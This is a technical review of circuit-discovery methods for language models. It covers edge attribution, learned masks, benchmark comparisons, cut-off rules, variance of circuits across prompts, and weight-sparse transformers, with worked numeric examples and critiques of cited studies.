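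Their method, GIM ("gradient interaction modifications"), changes the backward pass to deal with these problems. It flattens the attention shares, holds the normalisation factor constant and halves gradients through products, to estimate what would happen if all the interacting signals changed together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always the right estimate. If only one edge fails and another compensates, an effect of zero is correct. The joint estimate is more useful for explaining how the model produces its output on an ordinary run.

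### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) and similar methods avoid scoring edges one at a time. They give each edge a mask between 0 and 1 and set the input to node v to

Σᵤ [mᵤᵥzᵤ + (1 − mᵤᵥ)z′ᵤ]

A mask of 1 keeps the original signal, and a mask of 0 patches the edge completely. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, with the model's weights fixed, to minimise the difference from the full model's output plus a penalty on the sum of the masks. Rounding the masks at the end gives a circuit. The jointly learned ranking of Arora and colleagues, from the previous section, uses a related approach but is meant to work at many circuit sizes.

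In the OR example, this method would not discard both edges, because that would change the output. But nothing in its objective favours keeping both. Any two masks that sum to 1 reproduce the output exactly and incur the same penalty, so which edge is kept depends on the starting values. Learned masks therefore take interactions into account but still tend to leave out redundant paths.

Masks and gradient scores can also be combined. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Mondorf and colleagues that starts Edge Pruning from EAP-IG scores. A hybrid version then averages the result with the scores of three gradient methods.

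### Results on a common benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides the most systematic comparison. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, so the result doesn't depend on choosing a particular number of edges to keep.

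The benchmark summarises the curve in two ways. Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. Circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness, so higher is better. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out edges that hurt performance on the task. CPR is therefore suited to finding edges that promote a behaviour, while CMD is a better test of whether a circuit behaves like the model.

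The table gives CMD for three of the combinations, from Mueller and colleagues and from Arad and colleagues.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
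| Hybrid of masks and gradient scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Scores for whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – |

Every method except random scoring does well on GPT-2, so that task no longer separates them. On Qwen-2.5, exact patching does much worse than the gradient estimates that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they could run it on only a few examples, and it ignores interactions. They also trained a small network to contain a known IOI circuit. In that network, exact patching ranked true edges above false ones only 28% of the time, compared with 81% for the best version of EAP-IG. Guessing would give 50%, so a score this low suggests a systematic problem, not just noise from too few examples.

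Patching one edge disturbs every path that uses it, so scoring whole paths from input to output is appealing. Path scoring matches the best results on GPT-2 but does only slightly better than random scores on Qwen-2.5.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, replaced the usual greedy selection of edges with an optimiser that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. Its circuits had much higher total scores but were hardly more faithful. They attribute the small improvement to inaccurate scores. Interactions between edges would have the same effect, because the importance of a set of edges would then differ from the sum of their scores.

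The scores of 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI changed sign when recalculated on ten resamples of the data. Removing such unstable edges made the circuits better at the task, raising CPR on the validation set from 2.93 to 3.19, but it also made them less like the model, more than doubling CMD from 0.041 to 0.097.

GIM has the highest reported average CPR, 2.13 compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG, but the two methods have similar CMD. Part of GIM's lead is doubtful. Edin and colleagues say they used the public test set, but their scores for EAP and EAP-IG exactly match those that Arad and colleagues report for the private set. On the public set, Nikankin and colleagues' EAP-IG baseline scored 2.49, 2.27 and 5.62 on IOI for GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, all higher than GIM's 2.24, 2.02 and 3.54. GIM still scores higher on the other three model-task combinations that both groups tested.

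Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimates the effects of single components less accurately than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. If GIM's advantage on the benchmark is real, this supports the view that finding a good circuit doesn't depend on accurately estimating the effects of single components.

### The choice of replacement signal

Patching replaces an edge's original signal with another, and the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of edges. In a hypothetical example, three edges each add their signal to the metric. The first always carries 10. The second carries information about the topic, with a value of 3 on both prompts and an average of 0.5 over the dataset. The third indicates whether the subject is plural (1) or singular (−1), and its average is 0.

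| Edge | Effect of replacing with zero | Effect of replacing with the average | Effect of using the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Number of the subject | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The top-ranked edge differs with each choice of replacement value. Replacing a signal with zero favours edges that carry large constant signals, such as massive activations. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, criticise earlier searches for a "language network" for using zeroing, which can push activations outside their normal range and damage the model whatever the component does. Averages are safer but can also be values that never occur in practice. Hanna and colleagues instead used altered prompts to find circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

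On MIB, EAP's circuits for GPT-2 on IOI had a CMD of 0.03 with altered prompts, 0.29 with averages, and 0.30 with a constant trained to do as little harm as possible. This comparison favours altered prompts because the benchmark also uses them to measure faithfulness.

The altered prompt also determines which behaviour the circuit explains. If a researcher changes "keys" to "key", the edges that lead the model to predict a verb carry nearly the same signal in both prompts, so they score close to zero, even though the model might predict neither "are" nor "is" without them. The resulting circuit explains how the model selects between the two verbs. To find out why it predicts a verb at all, the researcher needs an altered prompt that should continue with a different kind of word.

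## Where to cut: thresholds and the sum of weak connections

After scoring a network's edges, researchers must choose a cut-off below which edges are left out of the circuit. The excluded edges may each have a negligible score and still matter together. Suppose a graph has 30,000 edges, about as many as GPT-2 small has, and their effects on the output add. Suppose also that 300 of them have strength 1 and the other 29,700 have strength 0.01. The strong edges all have the same sign, so they contribute 300. If the weak edges share that sign, they contribute 297, and discarding them would lose half the effect. If their signs are random, their sum has a typical size of 0.01 × √29,700, or about 1.7, and discarding them would hardly matter.

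A small imbalance between the signs can change this. If 55% of the weak edges are positive and 45% are negative, they add up to about 30, a tenth of what the strong edges contribute. A cut-off is therefore safe only if the discarded edges cancel or are small in total. A ranking by absolute score can't show whether they cancel.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how small effects accumulate in a real model. It uses ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a threshold. In the copying task, a prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and the model must predict the sixth. In Pythia-410M, with a threshold of 0.00025 nats, ACDC removed 77,137 of the 80,581 edges. If every removal had added just under the threshold to the KL divergence from the full model, the total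 would have been about 19 nats. The actual total was 0.285 nats, so most removals must have had much smaller effects or partly cancelled out. Even so, it was more than 1,000 times the threshold for a single edge.

### Rules for choosing a cut-off

ACDC, for example, uses a fixed score as its threshold, so the circuit's size depends on the model. The thresholds that Bayat Makou and colleagues chose kept 2.6% of the edges in Pythia-1.4B and 32.9% in Pythia-70M. The threshold is also in the metric's units, so a value that works for KL divergence can't be reused for a difference in probabilities.

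Keeping the n highest-scoring edges makes circuits easy to compare because they are all the same size. But nothing about the task determines n, and the top edges may not form complete paths. If every edge into a component carries the altered prompt's signal, keeping its outgoing edges has no effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ranked edges by EAP-IG and kept as many as ACDC had. In the four larger Pythia models, these circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. They attribute the gap to disconnected edges, but the comparison changes both the scoring method and the selection rule, so it doesn't show which caused the gap.

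Another approach is to add edges until the circuit reaches a target faithfulness. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) did this in some of their experiments in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They define unfaithfulness as the distance between faithfulness and 1, and chose the circuit size at which average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the average was still above 0.2 with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the graph.

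This rule has the advantage of testing all the discarded edges together, but adding edges doesn't always make a circuit more faithful. On one verb-agreement prompt, unfaithfulness reached 0.267 with only 31 edges, then rose to about 80 in larger circuits. The first circuit to meet a target may therefore have met it by luck. Wu and colleagues suggest scoring a circuit by the worst unfaithfulness found at its size or any larger size, which they call pessimistic unfaithfulness.

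### Pruning attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use cumulative influence to prune attribution graphs. An attribution graph describes the model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the transcoder features active at each position, the most likely output tokens, and error nodes for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge's weight is the source's activation times the virtual weight to the target, with attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values for that prompt. The weights of the edges into a feature therefore add up to its input, apart from constant terms.

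To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of the absolute values entering the same target. Suppose an output token receives 6 from feature A, 3 from B and −1 from C. Their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If feature D supplies half of A's input, D has an indirect influence of 0.5 × 60% = 30% through A. Adding up such products over all paths gives each node's influence on the output. They keep the most influential nodes until these account for a chosen fraction of the total, then do the same for the remaining edges.

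This rule is conservative about cutting weak edges because it adds up absolute values, so edges that cancel each other still count towards the total. The table applies the four rules to the opening example, assuming that every edge leads directly to the output.

| Rule | Edges kept if the weak ones share a sign | Edges kept if the weak ones have random signs |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.1 | 300 | 300 |
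| Top 1,000 scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% of the full effect | 24,030 | about 270 |
| 80% of the summed magnitude | 18,060 | 18,060 |

Only the faithfulness target takes the signs into account. The cumulative rule keeps 17,760 weak edges that together contribute almost nothing when their signs are random, and the fixed score cutoff discards half the effect when they share a sign. The faithfulness target would be the best choice here, but it can be misleading if the weak edges cancel on the test prompts and not on others.

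### Comparing an edge with its neighbours

All these rules can discard the main input to a component that handles only small signals. Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009) designed the disparity filter for this problem in *Extracting the Multiscale Backbone of Complex Weighted Networks*. The filter compares each edge with the others at the same node. If a node has k edges and one of them carries a share p of their total strength, the filter calculates

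(1 − p)^(k − 1)

This is the probability that the edge would have at least that share if the total were divided at random, like a stick broken at k − 1 random points. The filter keeps the edge if the probability is below a chosen level at either end. For example, an edge with half the total strength at a node with ten edges has a probability of 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, so it would pass at the 1% level. At a node with many edges, an edge must be about 4.6 times the average strength to pass at that level.

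The filter doesn't solve the problem of weak edges that add up. Suppose a node receives three edges of strength 1 and 297 of strength 0.01. If its total input were divided at random, each weak edge would have about a 61% chance of being at least as strong as it is. The filter would therefore discard all 297 at that node, even though together they supply about half the input. It would also keep the strongest input to a component that has no effect on the output. With 30,000 edges, a 1% threshold would let hundreds through by chance if strengths were divided at random.

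It is unclear whether anyone has tried the disparity filter on a trained network. ACDC, the EAP methods and attribution graphs all use other rules.

### How concentrated the scores are

The choice of rule would matter less if a clear gap separated strong edges from weak ones. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured how much of an attribution graph's total absolute weight different sets of edges hold, using graphs from small language models completing short factual prompts.

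| Edges kept | Share of total absolute weight |
|---|---|
| 625 | 78% |
| 9,546 | 91% |
| 18,690 | 94% |
| 36,350 | 96% |

The first 625 edges hold about 250 times as much weight each, on average, as the next 35,725. But reaching 96% of the total weight takes 58 times as many edges as reaching 78%, and these figures don't identify a natural place to stop. They also measure weight rather than effect, so a strong edge into a feature that barely influences the output counts in full. The published figures aren't entirely consistent. Parekh says that a separate group of about 6,200 edges carries 45% of the total influence, which can't be a share of the same total as the 78% because the two add up to more than 100%.

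Coarser units can make influential components easier to identify. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied how a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. When they patched the whole attention or feed-forward part of a layer, attention in layers 21 and 24 and the feed-forward parts of layers 31 and 35 stood out from the rest. EAP-IG scores summed by layer also peaked at layer 24, with a second peak at layers 31 to 35, and this pattern barely changed with the number of top scores included.

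This is reassuring for claims about layers, but a list of individual edges may be less stable, because different edges in the same layer can replace one another without changing the layer's total.

### Scoring edges by conductance

A cut-off can also fail because the scores put edges in the wrong order. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a signal by the average slope of the metric along the path between the prompts. This can mislead when the signal changes most where the slope is small. Wu and colleagues instead use conductance, which multiplies each small change in the signal by the slope at that point:

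conductance = Σₖ slopeₖ × (change in the signal during step k)

The paper's proof that conductance and EAP-IG can disagree uses an example with three equal stages. The first edge's signal rises by ⅓, then 1, then ⅓, while the slope is 1, then 0, then 1. Its true contribution, which conductance gives correctly, is ⅓ + 0 + ⅓ = ⅔. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average slope of ⅔, which gives 10/9. The second edge's signal rises by 1 at each stage with a slope of ⅓, so both methods correctly give 1. If only one edge can stay, EAP-IG keeps the first, even though the second contributes more.

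Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when their contributions are additive. The proof doesn't cover edges that interact, such as two inputs to an OR gate. In practice, their method (CEAP) was not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG. They suggest that patching the discarded edges moves the network off the path used to calculate the scores, which could hide any advantage.

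CEAP often made circuits more repeatable. For each task, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and found a circuit from each sample. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least about as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

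If a set of edges carries everything that reaches the output, as all the edges into the final layer do, their conductance scores also add up to the whole change in the metric. When choosing a cut-off, researchers could therefore add up the signed scores of the discarded edges in such a set to estimate how much of the behaviour they are leaving out. This is only an estimate, because discarding edges elsewhere changes the signals that reach the final layer. Comparing the signed sum with the sum of the absolute scores would show how much the discarded edges cancel each other out.

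### Prompts on which the behaviour is weak

Wu and colleagues also measured how far the scores spread down the ranking. They sort a prompt's absolute scores from largest to smallest and calculate

μ = Σ (rank × share of the total score)

In the opening example, μ is about 7,600. It would fall to about 1,500 if the weak edges were ten times weaker, and would be about 15,000 if all the edges were equal. A higher μ therefore means that weak edges account for more of the total. Wu and colleagues call this heavy-tailedness, which is nearly the opposite of the term's usual meaning, because their "tail" is the long list of weak edges.

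They found that μ is usually higher when the behaviour is weaker, that is, when the metric differs less between the original and altered prompts. When the behaviour is stronger, the top edges contribute much more and the rest change little, a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a smaller share of the total score on prompts where the behaviour is weak. The correlations mostly held across tasks and templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, although many were not statistically significant once the circuits were faithful.

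This makes circuits look much worse on such prompts, but part of the difference comes only from dividing by a small number. Suppose the full model's metric changes by 0.005 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit produces changes of 0.055 and 0.4. The unfaithfulness is 10 on the first prompt and 0.2 on the second, although the circuit's absolute error is twice as large on the second. Wu and colleagues did generally find larger absolute errors where the behaviour was stronger.

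They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing. In the example, this gives an unfaithfulness of |0.505 − 0.455| ÷ 0.505, or about 0.10, instead of an average of 5.1. But errors on different prompts can then cancel, just as weak edges can cancel within a single prompt. Here the circuit overshoots by 0.05 on the first prompt and undershoots by 0.1 on the second. Adding the absolute errors before dividing avoids both problems and gives about 0.30.

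### Different circuits for different templates

Averaging scores over prompts can also hide edges that matter for only some prompts. Wu and colleagues' verb-agreement prompts come from 15 sentence templates. If an edge scores 1 on one template and zero on the other 14, its average is about 0.07, and it ranks below an edge that scores 0.1 on every template.

To see how much this matters, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the verb-agreement circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They also found differences between templates on IOI, on a task of predicting a later year, and in Pythia-160M. Since the number of possible templates is unlimited, they argue that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible. They interpret the differences as evidence that models use redundant algorithms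 where one would be enough.

The second conclusion seems too strong for verb agreement. In "The teachers the parent", the last word is the noun that determines the verb, so its number is available where the model makes its prediction. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention has to carry the number from an earlier position. These prompts would need different edges even if the model represented number and used it to choose the verb in the same way for both.

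Wu and colleagues also tested whether the circuits for these two prompts were interchangeable. The circuits had 754 and 712 edges and shared only about 164. On "The teachers the parent", the full model's metric was 0.12, but the circuit from the other prompt gave −0.22. They conclude that the borrowed circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction, but it may just have failed to transmit the signal. A circuit with no edges would give the altered prompt's value, which is probably negative too, and they don't report that value for this pair. On the other prompt, the borrowed circuit worked fairly well, with a metric of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model.

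Making a model sparser might force it to use the same edges for every template. Wu and colleagues tested this on small code models that Gao and colleagues (2025) had trained with most weights fixed at zero. The two tasks were to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark and to continue correctly after "else" or "elif". The circuits contained about 5.2% of the edges, so two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.03. The table shows the average overlap between circuits for different templates.

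| Model | Quotation marks | "else" or "elif" |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 1.9 million | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The overlap rises as the number of nonzero weights falls, but on the quotation-mark task even the sparsest model stays below the dense one. Overlap between circuits for the two tasks also rises, so the increase may only be due to there being fewer components that a circuit could include. The cut-off may also affect the overlap. Unfaithfulness was below 0.02 in every model in the table, far below the 0.2 that Wu and colleagues accepted for GPT-2 small on verb agreement. These circuits may therefore include many edges that the tasks don't need, and smaller circuits might overlap more or less.

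### Different edges with the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges also work differently. They extracted 75 circuits for the copying task, using prompts made from common words, rare words or a mixture. Each condition had three independent sets of prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.37 between circuits from different conditions and 0.39 between circuits from the same condition, so word frequency explained very little of the variation. Only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a condition, yet a circuit was about as accurate on the prompts used to extract another circuit as on its own prompts.

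This weakens the case for treating low overlap as evidence of different mechanisms. It doesn't fully answer Wu and colleagues, because varying how common the words are is a much smaller change than using a different sentence structure, and the overlap between their two groups of templates was far lower.

Keeping only the edges that every circuit shares can lose most of the accuracy. In the copying results for Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions retained 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Including edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. Redundancy could explain this, because if two searches keep different inputs to the same OR gate, the intersection contains neither.

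### Changing the threshold

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried the next looser and next stricter thresholds on their grid for each model. A circuit's transfer ratio is its average accuracy on the four single-frequency conditions divided by its accuracy on the mixed condition used to find it.

| Model | Edges kept (looser, chosen, stricter) | Transfer ratio (looser, chosen, stricter) |
|---|---|---|
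| Pythia-70M | 590, 436, 295 | 0.77, 0.76, 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 2,138, 1,396, 904 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 5,949, 3,444, 2,073 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 |
| Pythia-1B | 1,425, 939, 551 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.92 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3,770, 2,097, 1,197 | 0.91, 0.94, 0.88 |

The loosest circuits have two to three times as many edges as the strictest, but the ratio stays within 5.5 percentage points of its value at the chosen threshold. The conclusion that circuits transfer between common and rare words is therefore robust to the choice of threshold. However, the ratio would stay the same if a stricter threshold halved accuracy in every condition, so a stable ratio doesn't show that the circuits remain equally faithful.

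Parekh tested a wider range of settings by pruning each attribution graph in nine ways. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B. These averages depend partly on the settings chosen. If one setting keeps 500 edges and another keeps the same 500 plus 1,000 more, the overlap is 0.33 even though both rank the edges identically. Parekh also combined strict node limits with loose edge limits, and the reverse, so that no setting's circuit would simply contain another's.

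CIRCUS keeps the edges that survive every setting. This is less likely to discard redundant paths than intersecting separate searches, because all the settings start from the same scores. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the nodes in these circuits with those from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards the other answer by an average of 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that any setting kept. The surviving circuits contain influential nodes but miss a large part of the effect. For individual edges, the rank correlation between the number of settings an edge survived and the size of its estimated ablation effect was only 0.29.

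### Uncertain signs

Resampling the prompts can reveal edges whose scores are too noisy to rank. Nikankin and colleagues found that 6.5% of edges in Qwen-2.5 changed sign across ten samples of multiple-choice questions, somewhat fewer than in GPT-2 on IOI. They kept an edge only if the interval

mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation) ÷ √10

lay entirely on one side of a threshold. But they calculated the standard deviation across bootstrap resamples, each as large as the original dataset, so it already measures the uncertainty of the average score. Dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. An edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03 would pass with a threshold of zero, although the correct interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.08.

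Even this lenient filter can remove edges that matter collectively. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, it raised the average gap between the circuits' faithfulness and 1 from 0.03 to 0.28, but in Gemma-2 on the same task it reduced the gap from 0.06 to 0.04. An uncertain sign is therefore not enough reason to assume that an edge can be removed safely.

The signs of the scores also matter when the number of edges is limited. Suppose a circuit can have only three edges, and the scores are 5, −4, −4, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 6. Choosing the largest absolute scores gives 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, which reverses the behaviour. Choosing the most positive scores gives 5 + 3 + 3 = 11, almost twice the full effect. Nikankin and colleagues fill part of the circuit with the top positive edges and the rest by absolute score. In the example, choosing two positive edges first gives 5 + 3 − 4 = 4. On validation data, their method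 almost halved the gap for GPT-2 on IOI, from 0.041 to 0.022, but widened it on three of the other five model-task combinations. The best proportion of edges to choose as top positives varied, so they had to tune it for each combination.

### What to report about a cut-off

A report of a circuit should state the cutoff rule and its value, how the researchers chose them, and the numbers of edges available and kept. Bayat Makou and colleagues report most of this. For each model, they tried 11 thresholds and looked for circuits that kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy with a KL divergence below 0.5. A person then picked one from the shortlist. Someone else might choose differently, so it helps that the researchers also give the results for neighbouring thresholds.

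The report should also describe the discarded edges. Their signed and absolute scores show whether they are small or cancel out, and patching them all at once measures their joint effect. The patching test must keep only the circuit's edges intact, but many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit. For the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B, this looser test raised accuracy from 0.12 to 0.97, so most of the apparent success came from edges supposedly below the cut-off.

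Finally, readers need to know how much the circuit changes with new samples and templates, and how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random circuits each containing 2.5% of the edges have an overlap of about 0.01, while two each containing half the edges have an overlap of about 0.33. An overlap of 0.35 would therefore be far above chance for the small circuits but barely above chance for the large ones.

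## Training or rewriting networks so that few connections remain

If a network had few connections, researchers could examine every connection in a circuit and would not need a cut-off. They can get such a network by training it with most of its weights held at zero, or by rewriting a trained dense network in terms of new units with few connections between them.

### Training with most weights at zero

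In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with as few as one weight in 1,000 nonzero. After each step of Adam, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The matrices started dense and became steadily sparser over the first half of training. The researchers still computed gradients for the zeroed weights, so a weight could return if a single update made it large enough. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero.

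Size is a poor guide to importance in a finished network, but here training continues after each removal, so the remaining weights can adapt.

To measure how simple the resulting models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. One task was choosing the correct closing quotation mark, which Wu and colleagues also tested. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that reached a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct answer. A node is a hidden unit, a channel of an attention head, or a dimension of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. To find the set, they trained an on-or-off mask for every node and replaced the activations of removed nodes with their averages over the training text. The circuit's edges are the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

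At any given task loss, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. They were sufficient for the tasks because the search required them to reach the target loss. Gao and colleagues also tested whether they were necessary. Ablating a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance.

Counting edges favours sparse models. Ten sending and ten receiving units have 100 edges between them in a dense model, but they would have 0.1 on average in a model where only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the nonzero weights are placed at random. The number of nodes is a better test of whether a sparse model needs fewer parts.

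### Circuits small enough to read

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early feed-forward layer computes two values at the opening quotation mark. One indicates that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark closes the string. The four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them.

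A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. In a simplified version with a threshold of 0.15, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. With two open brackets in 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, so the model incorrectly closes only one.

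Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long nested lists would cause this mistake, and the lists did cause it, even in the full, unpruned model. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite mistake. These successful predictions are stronger evidence for the circuit than its low loss, because the search that found it did not use such inputs. Long lists also caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability, which may therefore use a similar method.

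### The cost of sparsity and a link to dense models

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of comparable ability, partly because the chips used for training are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. With the total number of parameters fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and the model better, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

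They therefore tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the dense and sparse models, in both directions, before every attention and feed-forward layer. Training rewards accurate translation. It also runs part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other, and penalises any resulting difference from the dense model's predictions.

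In a test with a sparse and a dense model, each with four layers, the researchers changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the bridges can locate a feature in the dense model, but not that the dense model connects its features the way the sparse model does.

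### Small circuits that the full model may not use

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing nodes with their averages is an incomplete test of faithfulness. Their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's values with its values from other texts and requires nodes with the same claimed meaning to be interchangeable.

In a 2026 replication, Drori trained weight-sparse models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Drori counted nodes instead of edges and found that the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. The advantage was smaller and less consistent on the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

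However, the same search found a circuit for a nonsensical task. In the original task, the model completes a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. A circuit of about 30 nodes achieved over 95% accuracy on this version, while the original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. A faithful search should not have found a circuit for the altered task, because the model is unlikely to have learned that task.

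The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. In the full model, one attention head attends to the name to predict the pronoun. The pruned circuit had no nodes for computing where to attend, so this head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining nodes carried a strong signal only at names. Some nodes also behaved differently after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one, and another classified sentences as questions only after pruning.

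Drori's last test compared how the circuits and the full model generalise. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the search used only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names have the same gender, the second rule always fails. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss found circuits that gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on these sentences.

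Normalisation makes it easier for such circuits to succeed. It amplifies the outputs of the remaining nodes, so a few of them can have an effect that required many in the full model. When Drori fixed the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the factors does not fully solve the problem.

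The criticism is weaker because Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas the original study set them to their averages. Drori used zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. The results also concern the search for circuits and don't show that sparse training itself fails.

A researcher working on parameter decomposition replied that similar failures occur in that field and suggested an explanation. Suppose three nodes contribute +5, −5 and +1 to the correct answer's score. The full model scores 1, but a search that keeps only the first node scores 5. In a large network, a search can almost always find some combination that gives the desired answer. The researcher suggested removing random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or the subsets whose removal does the most damage, instead of removing all of them at once.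 In the example, keeping the −5 node while removing the +1 node lowers the score to 0, which shows that the one-node circuit is wrong.

### Fewer weights without simpler decisions

Removing weights after training takes much less compute than sparse training, but it may not simplify the network's computation. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned image classifiers to 70% and 90% sparsity, retrained them to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes. To address problems that Drori had found, Zhang required the circuits to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and prevented normalisation from amplifying the remaining nodes.

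The circuits in the models pruned by 70% and 90% had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those in the dense model. Removing the same shares of weights at random, while keeping a circuit's nodes the same, would leave it with 3.3 and 10 times fewer. The pruned models' circuits included slightly more of the network's nodes (15.6–15.9%, compared with 15.0% in the dense model) and overlapped at least as much between classes. Zhang found clearer groups of strongly connected units in the pruned weights, but no sign that the decisions had become simpler.

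To test the circuits, Zhang pruned the dense model to 70% sparsity without retraining, then restored the weights that pruning had removed from one class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes overall, measured by the log-probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Learned masks can therefore find parts of a network that matter for a class, at least with these safeguards.

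Zhang suggests that a network trained to be sparse can organise its computation around few connections, whereas pruning removes connections from a network trained without that constraint. Testing this would require training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start.

### Explaining one weight at a time

If sparse training separates mechanisms, researchers might be able to explain individual weights without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this on feed-forward weights. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a number".

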